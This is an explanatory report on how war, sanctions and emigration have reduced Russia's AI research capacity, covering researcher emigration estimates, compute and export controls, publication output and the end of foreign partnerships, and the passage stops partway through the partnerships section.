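# How war, sanctions and emigration reshape a country's AI research capacity

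## What does a country need for AI research, and how can war and sanctions take it away?

A country's AI research capacity is its ability to produce new AI methods and models. This is harder to keep than the ability to use AI made elsewhere. A programmer in Moscow or Tehran can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and modify) and build a product on it, whatever happens to nearby laboratories. Inventing a better training method or training a competitive model from scratch takes skilled people, a great deal of processing power and several other things that cross borders. War or sanctions can interrupt access to all of these within weeks.

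The central case is Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Iran has faced sanctions of varying severity since 1979, and in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked it. Ukraine has had to keep its researchers working under bombardment.

### Five inputs

*Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018* (Konaev and Dunham, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists hardware, data, talent and investment as the inputs to AI progress. That list suits a country at peace, but under sanctions data is probably the smallest concern, since so much training text is on the open web. The commercial tools that researchers use every day and contact with colleagues abroad become much easier to lose. The five inputs that matter most in these cases are therefore people, compute, tools and services, money, and foreign contact.

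A country loses AI researchers mainly through emigration. Conscription adds to the loss because it takes some researchers into the army and drives others to leave before they are called up. Dobrynin (2025), in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, an article for the broadcaster RFE/RL, reports a new wave of departures after Russia's mobilisation in September 2022. By then, many of the specialists behind Kandinsky, an image generator that the state-controlled bank Sber had launched that summer, had already left.

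Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from the American company Nvidia. Export controls can stop new chips from arriving, and the existing ones then wear out. Dobrynin notes that Nvidia will not honour warranties on chips that reached Russia through intermediaries, so a GPU that burns out is lost.

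Bombing can take away compute faster than sanctions. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search company, along with one of Sber's and one serving the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Yandex says that all three survived and that it has moved them somewhere safer, but by its own account they were offline in late October, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Yandex recovered about 97% of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes and permanently lost the rest. Where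 the data was stored made a difference, because Russian law requires companies to keep data in Russia, whereas Ukraine had copied critical data to servers in allied countries.

Tools and services include rented cloud computing, programming software and paid access to foreign AI models. These usually disappear because a company decides to leave, sometimes before any law requires it to. *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022), an article in *Fortune*, reported a month into the invasion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had paused cloud sales to new Russian customers. It also cited the Russian Association of Electronic Communications, an industry body, which said that IT workers were emigrating partly to keep using the technology their jobs required.

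War and sanctions can reduce research funding through payment bans, recession and the departure of investors. Western governments cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for cross-border payments, and the historian Chris Miller told Vanian that firms across the economy would have less to spend on IT as a result. Konaev and Dunham put the state's share of Russian science funding at nearly 70%, which limited the harm that departing investors could do but left laboratories dependent on a budget that now also had to fund a war.

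Foreign contact means joint papers, visiting posts, conferences and shared code. Governments and universities can end formal partnerships overnight. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had helped to found the Moscow graduate university Skoltech in 2011, ended the partnership the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's most productive AI research partnerships were also the most at risk. Its AI researchers wrote 911 papers with American colleagues in 2021 and only 304 with Chinese ones, according to Stanford University figures that Vanian cites.

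### Sanctions, export controls and over-compliance

People use these terms loosely, and the differences matter for working out who caused a given loss.

Sanctions bar dealings with a named state, organisation or person, including payments and services as well as goods. The best-known American list is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control maintains. JD Supra's *U.S. Sanctions Update as of April 2024* (2024) explains that Americans may not transact with anyone on the list without a licence, wherever that person lives, and that the ban extends to companies in which listed persons hold a majority. Some licences are general and permit a whole category of transactions, as Stony Brook University's *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Regulations* explains to its researchers. A scientist whose work falls outside these licences needs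 individual permission.

A California foundation runs NeurIPS, one of the two largest AI conferences. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, American law counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, so the conference cannot accept a paper from an SDN or from anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with one. The Treasury put Skoltech on the SDN list in August 2022.

Export controls restrict listed goods, software and technical knowledge. Anyone who wants to send these to certain countries or users must first obtain a licence, which the government can refuse. The controls can also cover goods made abroad with American technology. Dobrynin describes how the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which uses such technology to make chips for much of the world, stopped supplying Russia after the 2022 rules came in. Export controls overlap with SDN listings,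 since the US Commerce Department keeps its own list of organisations to which exports need a licence, but they stop different things. An American professor can still review a Russian's paper when chips are controlled, and putting one institute on the SDN list does not stop a GPU from going to the unlisted university next door unless an export control also applies.

Some firms, banks and publishers over-comply with sanctions. Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, defined over-compliance in 2022 as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights*, 2025). In her report for the United Nations, she attributes much of it to fear of penalties, which deters even permitted dealings, especially by organisations that lack the expertise to be sure what the law allows.

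Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, released on 23 March, explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions for the first time. The handbook linked to a government search tool covering far more organisations than the SDN list. China's largest federation of technology professionals called a boycott, and by 27 March the conference had reversed the policy, according to Baptista, writing for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised. This over-compliance was accidental, so it is perhaps not what Douhan meant, but for four days it had the same effect on researchers at the extra organisations.

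More commonly, the obstacle is a bank. Many financial institutions refuse all transactions with Russia or Iran for fear of American enforcement, according to a lawyer at Pinsent Masons. A laboratory may therefore be legally allowed to buy a software subscription but unable to get it because no bank will send the payment.

### Russia's position before the invasion

Russia in 2021 was a minor producer of AI research with a few very good groups. Yandex led the companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), a survey by the state-backed NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, ranked Yandex 11th in the world among companies by papers in 2020 at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, just ahead of Apple and OpenAI. Samsung's Korean-owned laboratory in Moscow ranked second among company laboratories in Russia.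 Sber was well down the same list but was spending heavily, and in 2021 it backed a new research body, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI).

Skoltech published more at the top conferences than any other Russian university and was the only one in the world's top 100 at NeurIPS and ICML, ranking 98th. The Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, published the most journal papers of any Russian university, though the institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences published more.

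Russia's real asset was mathematical training. Konaev and Dunham accept that the Kremlin's hopes of AI leadership had some basis in the quality of Russian science teaching and in the country's record in programming and computational modelling. Yuri Nesterov, whose optimisation methods machine-learning researchers use to train neural networks, is near the top of the NTI centre's table of Russian AI researchers, but he had been working in Belgium since the 1990s. The centre reported that Russian specialists ranked first in the world for AI skills, but the same document reported a standing shortage of at least 5,000 data scientists. About 50,000 students graduated each year in related subjects, but the centre thought that only about 2,000, all from six universities, met employers' requirements. With so few qualified people, a modest number of departures could do a lot of damage.

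Russia published few AI papers. Konaev and Dunham found 7,095 English-language AI papers by Russian authors between 2010 and 2018, against 271,464 by Americans and 262,112 by Chinese authors, more than 35 times as many in each case. Their method misses work in Russian and undercounts company research. They also mention another limit on publication, the security service's vetting of papers at Moscow State University, which the journal *Nature* reported in 2015. The Russian centre had every reason to count generously, but it too found low output, with 1,120 journal papers in 2020. That was under 1% of the world total and put Russia in 22nd place. Iran, which was also under sanctions, published about 5,500 that year, so paper counts are not a reliable measure of how much sanctions hurt.

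A widely available figure for Russia's AI research output in 2019, fewer than 50 peer-reviewed papers, is wrong. Vanian reported it alongside figures of over 2,000 for the United States and over 1,500 for China, citing the AI Index, Stanford's annual compilation of statistics on the field. These cannot be national totals. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) attributes 3,513 papers in 2019 to American companies alone, or 19.2% of American output, which implies a total of around 18,000. The same calculation with government-affiliated papers gives about 28,000 for China.

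The small numbers seem to come from misreading a different chart in the same chapter, which plots countries by how many papers their universities and companies wrote jointly. That chart includes only countries with more than 1,000 peer-reviewed AI papers, and Russia is on it, so Russia's true output was at least twenty times what *Fortune* printed. If fewer than 50 is the right count of joint papers, it fits the NTI centre's complaint at the time that Russian companies hardly published and ought to work more with universities.

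Money was short. The centre estimated that the state spent 8.7 billion roubles on AI over 2018–2020, roughly $118 million at its translators' exchange rate, and that China spent about 350 times as much.

Russia also relied on foreign hardware. Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, entered the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest computers in November 2021, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. All three ran on Nvidia GPUs and AMD processors. Russia designed its own Elbrus and Baikal processors, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. A country in this position could train good models as long as suppliers in two or three other countries kept selling to it.

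### Timeline

- November 1979: The United States freezes Iranian assets after the seizure of its embassy in Tehran. In 1995 it bans nearly all American trade with Iran.
- December 2006: The UN Security Council imposes its first sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the UN measures end in January 2016 under the nuclear deal of 2015. The United States leaves that deal in May 2018 and restores its own sanctions.
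- March 2014: Russia annexes Crimea. The United States and the European Union respond with sanctions, and that summer they add limits on finance and on some technology exports.
- 24 February 2022: Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Washington announces export controls on chips and other technology the same day.
- September 2022: Russia mobilises reservists.
- September 2025: UN sanctions on Iran return, a month after Britain, France and Germany trigger the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal.
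- 2026: The United States and Israel attack Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September Amazon says it cannot restore access to what two of the three held.
- Mid-September 2026: Russia begins striking data centres in Ukraine, according to media reports that Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) cites.
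- 8–18 October 2026: Ukrainian drones hit data centres at Sasovo, Kaluga, Vladimir, Balakovo and St Petersburg. The Kaluga site, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, is Yandex's largest, according to the Ukrainian maker of the drones. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) expect that repairs could take months or years.

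## How many researchers left Russia after February 2022?

About one in fifty of Russia's publishing researchers left the country in the first three years of the full-scale war. Software developers left much faster, and roughly one in ten of the most active had moved by November 2022. No comparable count seems to exist for AI researchers, who probably left at a rate between the two.

All of these figures are inferred from public sources such as addresses on papers, online profiles and university staff lists, because reliable statistics on the migration of scientists barely exist. Each kind of source misses different people.

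### Following the addresses on papers

Almost every scientific paper lists where its authors work. Subbotin and Aref (2021), in *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, used these addresses to track everyone who had published from Russia between 1996 and early 2020, more than 659,000 author profiles in the Scopus database. They identified the country that appeared most often on each person's papers each year and recorded an emigration when it changed from Russia to another country. A chemist with a Russian address in 2012 and only an American one in 2015 counts as having moved to the United States. A researcher who adds a foreign address for a visiting post but keeps the Russian one does not count as having moved, because Russia is still among the most frequent countries.

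Subbotin and Aref used these moves to calculate a net migration rate, which is arrivals minus departures per 1,000 researchers in the country. In 2000, 12.7 researchers per 1,000 arrived and 21.4 left, for a net rate of −8.7. The rate rose to +1.6 in 2014 and fell to −1.5 by 2018. The baseline for judging the war years is therefore a slight net loss of researchers, which Subbotin and Aref thought was better described as "brain circulation" than brain drain.

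The exchange was less balanced in quality. In the physical sciences, which in Scopus include computer science, emigrants received about 53 citations a year, immigrants 29 and people who never moved 10. Moving may have caused part of that gap, since Subbotin and Aref counted citations up to 2020, long after many of the emigrants had settled abroad.

Subbotin and Aref also put the "net drain" from computer science at 12.7%. They added emigrants and people who had only passed through Russia, subtracted immigrants and returners, and divided by everyone who had moved in any direction, so the figure is not the share of its computer scientists that Russia lost. Computer science ranked seventh of 22 disciplines on this measure, behind mathematics and neuroscience. An earlier study that they cite found that most emigrants in computer and information science never returned, whereas another found that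 mathematicians' moves were mostly temporary.

Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, applied the same idea to the war years. Between 2022 and 2024, Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers each year, about five times the net loss of 2018 and close to the loss of 2000. Almost every field lost people, and physics and astronomy, computer science and mathematics lost the most. Lovakov works at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

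Russian media compared the new emigration rate to the one that accompanied the collapse of the Soviet Union. Subbotin and Aref's data start in 1998, so they support comparisons only as far back as the turn of the century.

The net migration rate also falls when foreigners stop coming. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that foreigners made up 7% of the scholars working in Russia in 2021 and 2% two years later. A drop of five percentage points across the whole workforce would be twice the entire net loss Lovakov measured, so the newspaper's figure must be based on a different definition of the workforce or of a foreign scholar. Still, some of the 0.8% is surely foreigners going home.

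Affiliation data have other gaps, some of which matter a great deal for AI. Almost half of the profiles in Subbotin and Aref's data had only one paper, which is not enough to detect a move. A machine-learning researcher who leaves a Moscow university for a company in London and stops publishing disappears from the data. Someone who moves to Yerevan but keeps a Russian post may still appear to live in Russia. Papers also take months or years to appear, so the address on a 2023 paper can reflect a 2022 decision, and data for the most recent years are always incomplete.

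The largest affiliation-based figure, over 5,500 scholars leaving Russia in 2023 alone, is also the least useful. It comes from Ding's *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which used OpenAlex, a free database with wider coverage than Scopus. Ding counts people as departed only if they had published from Russia before 2014 and never gave a Russian address on any paper after that. Taken literally, this excludes a mathematician who published from Moscow until 2021 and from Berlin afterwards, the kind of person the war drove out.

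Ding also fitted a statistical model that shows a jump in departures in 2022 and then a steeper trend. The data end in 2023, so the steeper trend is just the difference between two years. Departures in this dataset began to rise around 2020, so the invasion cannot explain the whole increase. Ding suggests that some scholars anticipated trouble, which is possible.

### Profiles and staff lists

Journalists at Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tried two other methods. For Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* they used ORCID, an international register where researchers list their employers. In October 2023 it held over 130,000 profiles of people working at Russian institutions. The journalists estimated that at least 2,500 researchers had left since the invasion, and they built up the number in steps:

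- More than 600 people had already changed their employer to one abroad.
- Researchers usually wait six to twelve months before updating a profile, so the journalists scaled this up to about 1,600.
- They added 900 people who had lost a Russian job, listed a new country without naming an employer, or deleted their Russian employment.

They called the total of 2,500 conservative, which seems generous, because only 600 are observed moves to a job abroad. Another 1,000 are a projection, and the remaining 900 must include some people who are still in Russia. But ORCID probably also misses many people who left. According to Chemistry World's *Estimates suggest at least 2500 scientists have left Russia*, large Russian universities require staff who publish to register, and some universities created accounts in bulk. People who never asked for a profile may never update it.

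The newspaper's other count is smaller but more reliable. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) compared archived staff lists of ten leading universities from 24 February 2022 with the lists for 2023. Some 8,600 names had gone, including those of 2,300 academic staff. The journalists then searched social media and scholarly websites for each academic and identified 270 who had left Russia, 195 of them Russian and 75 foreign. They left out anyone who had moved abroad but still worked for a Russian university. The other 2,000 or so academics missing from the 2023 lists may have retired, changed jobs or emigrated undetected.

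At least 27 of the Russians, about one in seven, were computer scientists, and another 34 were physicists or mathematicians. Half of the Russians had publicly opposed the war.

The staff lists show that losses were uneven across institutions, which national averages don't show. HSE accounted for 160 of the 270. Skoltech lost almost a third of its faculty, mostly 35 professors with American passports who, according to the rector, resigned together in August 2022, the month the US added the institute to its SDN sanctions list. Sanctions, more than the war itself, seem to have caused those resignations.

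About half of the professors at St Petersburg State University's faculty of mathematics and computer science left within a year, according to T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war*. Yandex and Gazprom had helped fund the faculty.

### Do the academic counts agree?

The two estimates are closer than their raw numbers make them appear. The ORCID figure of 2,500 out of 130,000 is about 1.9%, and Lovakov's 0.8% a year comes to about 2.4% over three years.

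The two counts cover different periods, though. The ORCID count stops in October 2023, twenty months after the invasion, and Lovakov's rate gives a loss of only 1.3% over that time. Some of the remaining difference arises because Lovakov subtracts arrivals and the journalists do not. If the doubtful 900 are dropped, the ORCID figure falls to 1.2%. Both methods therefore suggest a loss of between 1% and 2% by late 2023.

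Official headcounts show a much smaller loss. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports HSE statistics that put the number of researchers in Russia at 338,900 in early 2024, only 1,800 fewer than in 2021. If the whole workforce had left at Lovakov's rate, about 2,700 people would have gone each year. The two are compatible because institutes also hire, and a new graduate counts the same as a professor in a headcount. The same statistics imply a fall of 5,800 between 2020 and 2021, before the invasion.

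The Russian Academy of Sciences has given some far larger numbers. Its chief scientific secretary, Nikolay Dolgushin, said that the number of highly qualified researchers leaving each year had risen from 12,000 in 2012 to 70,000 in 2021. The 2021 figure cannot be a count of emigrating researchers, because 70,000 was about a fifth of the research workforce, and headcount fell by less than 6,000 that year. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* cites another Academy figure of more than 50,000 researchers lost in five years, which may include retirements and people who left science for other work.

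How many have come back is also disputed. The Academy's president has said that those who left in 2022 are returning in large numbers and that the danger has passed. Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, contrasts this claim with Lovakov's result. Kamalov and Sergeeva (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, cite studies in which 15% to 45% of Russian emigrants had returned.

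Those studies cover emigrants in general, and scientists with jobs abroad may be less likely to return. If the same range applied to the ORCID leavers, between 1,400 and 2,100 of the 2,500 would still be away. Lovakov's rate includes returners once they publish from Russia again, and it was still strongly negative over 2022–2024. That is decent evidence against the Academy president's claim, though a wave of returns in 2024 would hardly show up yet.

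### Software developers

Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, used data from February 2021, when researchers had mapped the home countries of very active developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Each had made at least 100 commits, or saved changes, to public projects in 2019 and 2020. In June 2022, and again in November after the mobilisation, Wachs rechecked the profiles of the 15,543 who had been in Russia. He did the same for 19,808 developers in ten countries of central and eastern Europe.

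By November, 11.1% of the Russian group listed a new country, up from 7.4% in June. In the comparison countries, the figure was 2.8%. The difference of 8.3 percentage points, or about 1,300 developers, is a rough measure of the additional movement caused by the war.

A further 13.2% of the Russian group had removed or obscured their location, against 2.4% elsewhere. Some had probably left and not settled yet. Others had reason to hide that they lived in Russia, since a freelancer in Moscow might lose foreign clients. Wachs cannot tell the two groups apart, so he estimates that 11% to 30% of active Russian and Belarusian developers left.

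The developers who left had been more productive than those who stayed, averaging 418 commits against 301. They were 11.1% of the developers but had made 14.0% of the code contributions. They were also more likely to have worked with developers abroad (43% against 24%). When Wachs removed them from a map of who had worked with whom, the Russian network broke into more pieces than when he removed the same number of people at random, a test he repeated a thousand times.

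The study's first snapshot was taken a year before the invasion, so some of the moves may have happened before the invasion too. GitHub does not check locations, so a developer in Russia could claim to live in Cyprus. The comparison with neighbouring countries helps account for the early moves but not for false locations, because sanctions gave only developers in Russia a strong reason to use them.

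Russian officials have given a similar figure, saying that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and had not returned, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Wachs cites a state estimate that up to 10% of IT specialists had left by December 2022. If both figures describe the same people, Russia had about a million IT specialists. Most of them maintained systems or built ordinary software, so the 100,000 figure is a poor guide to how many people capable of AI research had left.

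### Why developers moved more than academics

Part of the difference comes from how the moves were measured. A developer can change a GitHub profile in a minute, while an academic's move shows up only when a journal prints the new address. Wachs also counts everyone who left, without subtracting arrivals. But the gap between 2% and 11% is too big for measurement to be the main reason, especially as the developers had only nine months to leave and Lovakov's academics had three years.

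A developer with a foreign client can move to Tbilisi and be working again the following week, and a company that leaves Russia can move its staff together and keep paying them. An academic usually has to find a vacant post, and a biologist or experimental physicist also needs a laboratory. Most academic moves take at least one hiring season. An HSE historian who went to Israel in March 2022 told Novaya Gazeta Europe that it was nearly impossible to find a place in another academic system when thousands of others were arriving.

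Age and sex also matter. Wachs notes that men, most of them young, make up around 90% of open-source contributors, so most of his sample faced the threat of conscription. *ASU study examines the exodus of Russia's educated* (ASU News, 2023) describes interviews with 47 emigrants who left around the start of the war. All were between 25 and 40, and most worked in technology or media. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so they are an illustration, not a representative sample of everyone who left.

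### Where they went

Researchers and developers went to some of the same places, but in different proportions. Lovakov found that Germany, the United States and Switzerland received most of the academics, while Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan became more important destinations. Moves to China and India did not rise significantly, despite the size of their universities and Russia's political turn towards both countries. In the ORCID profiles, the flow to Israel rose by 175%, while the flows to Britain, France and the United States each fell by more than 20%. Those three countries still received the most researchers in absolute numbers.

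The developers scattered more widely. The United States received the largest share, 12%, followed by Germany with 9%, Georgia with 7%, and then the Netherlands, Armenia, Cyprus and Turkey. Wachs estimates that arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled the number of active developers in Georgia and raised it by 42% in Armenia. Visa-free entry to several of these countries explains much of this pattern.

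### AI researchers

AI researchers resemble both software developers and other academics. They can move their work almost as easily as developers can, because it needs a laptop and access to GPUs, which can be anywhere. Many are young, and many of the best worked for companies rather than universities. But doctoral students and professors in machine learning still depend on a supervisor, a post and a visa, as other academics do. Losses among AI researchers were therefore probably higher than the 2.4% for all academics, which fits Lovakov's finding that computer science was among the worst-hit fields. For people in company laboratories, the 11% for developers is probably a better guide.

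The best-documented departure of a whole team is from Yandex. In 2024 its Dutch-registered parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors, kept several international units and renamed itself Nebius Group, which now rents out AI computing from data centres outside Russia. Bloomberg reported that about 26,000 staff would stay with the Russian business and that the new company employed about 1,300 people in places such as Finland and Serbia.

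That is just under 5% of the combined workforce, but it is not an emigration rate, because Nebius had hired some of its people abroad and other former Yandex engineers went to different employers. The headcount also understates the loss to Russia, because these people had built AI infrastructure together and could continue to do so, whereas an emigrating professor usually starts again alone. Something similar happened on a smaller scale to Sber's Kandinsky team.

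HSE lost the most staff of any university in the newspaper's comparison. Researchers at its computer science faculty had 17 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 (HSE University, *17 Articles by Researchers of HSE Faculty of Computer Science Accepted*, 2022) and 12 in 2023 (HSE University, *Every Article on NeurIPS Is Considered a Significant Result*, 2023), but a difference of five papers could easily be chance.

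The national count of papers by Russian specialists at the highest-ranked AI conferences rose from 83 in 2023, as reported in the science ministry's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*, to 111 in the ministry's report a year later. These counts don't measure how many researchers left, because those who stay can write more papers and emigrants can keep a Russian affiliation for years.

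### Did 70–80% of the best AI workers leave?

Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russia's technology sector, told the Wall Street Journal that she estimated 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers had left. She now lives in Prague, where she co-founded a company that automates human-resources paperwork. She knows the hiring market, and her remark that top AI engineers are very hard to find in Russia is believable. But the percentage is one entrepreneur's impression, and it may be too high because emigrants tend to know other emigrants.

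The claim that 70–80% of the very best left is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Only 11% of developers in general left, so emigration would have had to be extremely selective. Wachs did find that those who left were better, but this 11.1% of developers accounted for only 14.0% of the code. Even if everyone who had deleted a profile or hidden a location had also left, the total would be 27.8%. The rise in conference papers is weaker evidence against the claim, because many strong engineers in Russian companies never published.

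The claim might be true of a small enough elite, since half of one St Petersburg faculty left. It may also be true if "have left" includes earlier emigration, because some of the most famous Russian researchers in the field, including Nesterov, moved abroad decades ago.

It would not be difficult to check how many of Russia's best machine-learning researchers left. Lodha (2025), in *ML Publication Trends*, has already compiled authors and affiliations for three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, up to 2024. Someone could list every author who gave a Russian address at these conferences between 2019 and 2021, decide in advance who counts as the best (say, those with three or more papers), and look up where each of them works now. Authors who have stopped publishing would have to be searched for by hand on LinkedIn, GitHub and company websites, because many will have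 gone into industry. Doing the same for Poland or Turkey would show how many would have moved anyway. With perhaps a few hundred names on the Russian list, the work would take a few weeks.

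## What happened to Russian research output, partnerships and priorities?

Russian scientists have published far less in international journals and at conferences since 2022, and they write a smaller share of their joint papers with Europeans and Americans. AI researchers seem to have been less affected than most, though there is little evidence on them.

The fall could have happened because researchers left the country, because those who stayed found it harder to publish and travel abroad, or because they had less money and equipment. Which of these happened matters for policy, since open visas help researchers leave, bans on joint work isolate those who stay, and export controls limit their equipment.

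### Economists before and after the invasion

The most careful study, *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025), covers only economists. It followed 1,266 who worked at Russian institutions before the war. Economists do not need laboratories, so a shortage of imported equipment can hardly explain a change in their output.

For each of them, Sánchez Bachiller picked the two most similar economists with no Russian affiliation, matching them exactly on academic age (time since first publication) and as closely as possible on recent journal papers, total works and citations. The matching worked well. Authors in both groups averaged about 3.2 papers a year and received 61 or 62 citations on average, whereas the unmatched pool had averaged 224 citations.

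A difference-in-differences comparison then estimated the war's effect as the change in the Russian group minus the change in the matched group. The economists in Russia published 9.4% fewer journal papers than they otherwise would have. Emigration does not explain the drop, because authors no longer count as Russian in the calculation once they move to a foreign institution.

Sánchez Bachiller blames the drop in the economists' journal papers on barriers to international journals. Their work in English fell by about 11%, while their papers in other languages did not. Their working papers and books showed no statistically significant drop either, which Sánchez Bachiller takes to mean that they were as productive as before. That inference is weak, because the estimated drop in working papers and books was 9.5%, almost the same as for journal papers, but with more than twice the margin of error.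 Total output fell by 14%. Losing co-authors or taking over a departed colleague's teaching would produce much the same figures as being turned away by foreign editors.

Sánchez Bachiller compared citations to 1,320 papers that Russia-based authors had published before 2022 with citations to 16,799 other papers from the same journal issues. The war could not have changed the quality of papers already in print, but citations to the 1,320 papers still fell by about 6%. The drop was largest in 2023, at around 13%, and citations recovered in 2024.

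Foreigners cited Russian economics papers almost as often as before. Nearly all of the fall in citations came from authors in Russia, who cited the papers about 42% less. Sánchez Bachiller attributes this to Russians publishing less and therefore citing each other less, but a 9.4% fall in papers cannot by itself cause a 42% fall in citations. Still, the foreign citations are good evidence against a widespread foreign boycott, at least in economics.

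Economists who left Russia produced about 55% more works and 25% more journal papers than similar economists who stayed, although the second figure is only marginally significant. Those who moved in 2022 gained the most, while those who moved in 2023 or 2024 showed no clear gain in papers. Sánchez Bachiller warns against attributing the difference to emigration, because economists with good foreign contacts find it easier both to leave and to publish.

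### All fields

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science*, studied every field in Web of Science, an index of mostly international journals. They expected the war to have little effect on collaboration. Russia's output dropped sharply after 2022, but the share of its papers with a foreign co-author stayed fairly steady from month to month. They concluded that foreign scientists had not abandoned their Russian colleagues and attributed the decline in output to "internal factors" such as repression and emigration.

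One of Zhang and colleagues' checks supports this. In the 30 Russian journals that carry the most Russian work, where foreign editors have little influence, the number of articles by Russian authors fell by 25% between 2022 and 2023. But the researchers did not measure repression or emigration. The steady proportion of joint papers also means that these fell about as fast as all the others, and the proportion does not change when a Chinese co-author replaces a German one. Many papers from 2022 and 2023 must also have begun before the invasion.

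Their account of Russian science policy suggests that output also fell because the state stopped rewarding some kinds of publication. From 2013 the 5top100 programme paid universities to climb the world rankings, and they published much more as a result. Konaev and Dunham report that Russia rose from 14th to 7th in the world by volume of papers between 2012 and 2018. The successor programme, launched in 2021, abandoned the rankings and counts journal papers but not conference papers. Some of the output lost after 2022 probably existed only because universities had been paying for it.

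Ding used the largest dataset, 1,533,758 Russian publications from 2000 to 2023 in OpenAlex. Ding found a jump in departures in 2022 using an interrupted time series, which fits a straight line to the yearly number of departures and lets it jump and change slope in 2014 and again in 2022. The model has no comparison country, so its estimate of the war's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed in 2022.

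A bigger problem is that Ding's definition of "departed", taken literally, leaves out anyone who kept publishing from Russia after 2014 and emigrated later. A chemist who published from Kazan in 2016 and moved to Leipzig in 2022 is neither "departed" nor "stayed". The definition would count someone as departing in 2022 only if they had published nothing from Russia for eight years and then published from abroad.

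More than 5,500 people are unlikely to have done something like that in 2023, so Ding probably counted departures with a different rule, given in the paper's supplement. That rule records a departure in the first year when all of a person's papers carry foreign addresses, which does catch the chemist. But Ding keeps only departures without a return by the end of 2023, when the data stop. A physicist who spent 2016 in Paris and published from Moscow again in 2018 is not counted, while one who spent 2023 in Paris is, even if they published from Moscow again in 2025. Departures would therefore rise towards the end of the series even in peacetime. That may be why they began to climb in 2020, and it inflates the jump in 2022 by an unknown amount.

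Ding also found that the number of people publishing with a Russian address fell 18%, from about 283,000 in 2021 to about 232,000 in 2023. Gaps in the database are unlikely to have caused the fall, since OpenAlex lacked a country for the same 42% of the world's publications in both years. Emigration cannot explain it either, because Russia was losing under 1% of its researchers a year. Most of the missing 51,000 were presumably still in Russia and had published nothing that OpenAlex recorded.

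### Which explanation fits?

| Study | Fewer people | Barriers to publishing or travel | Less money or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez Bachiller | Not the cause: the study follows individuals while they remain in Russia | Likely, since only work in English clearly fell | Equipment is unlikely in economics; the study does not test pay or grants |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cannot tell | Foreign rejection is unlikely to be the whole cause, since Russian journals shrank too | Cannot tell |
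| Ding | Too few left to explain the fall in active authors | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The evidence therefore counts most clearly against emigration as the main cause of the fall in the number of papers. Emigration may still have greatly harmed the quality of research, which none of these studies measures well. Outside economics, nobody has yet separated the effects of barriers from those of shortages.

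Ding found that researchers who stayed in Russia wrote fewer papers on nuclear physics, plasma physics and some kinds of materials science, and more on food security and the domestic economy. The paper attributes the declines to sanctions on equipment. But the trends are straight lines fitted to several years of counts, so they cannot show whether a field began to shrink in 2015 or in 2022, let alone why. A placebo test in the supplement, which assigns scholars to groups at random, shows that the method does not produce false effects, but it does not test whether the war changed what people studied.

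Other evidence suggests that money and equipment were short. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* reports that planned funding for AI from outside the state budget fell from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) quotes an unnamed manager at a sanctioned university as saying it was "impossible to buy anything for the university".

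### Partnerships

MIT was one of the first institutions to leave, ending its partnership with Skoltech. Governments and large laboratories followed. Germany suspended official scientific cooperation, and DESY, its particle-accelerator centre, stopped visits, conferences and joint papers with Russian institutions. The French research agency CNRS suspended new projects, the United States began to wind down joint government research, and the European Union expelled Russia from Horizon Europe, its main research programme.

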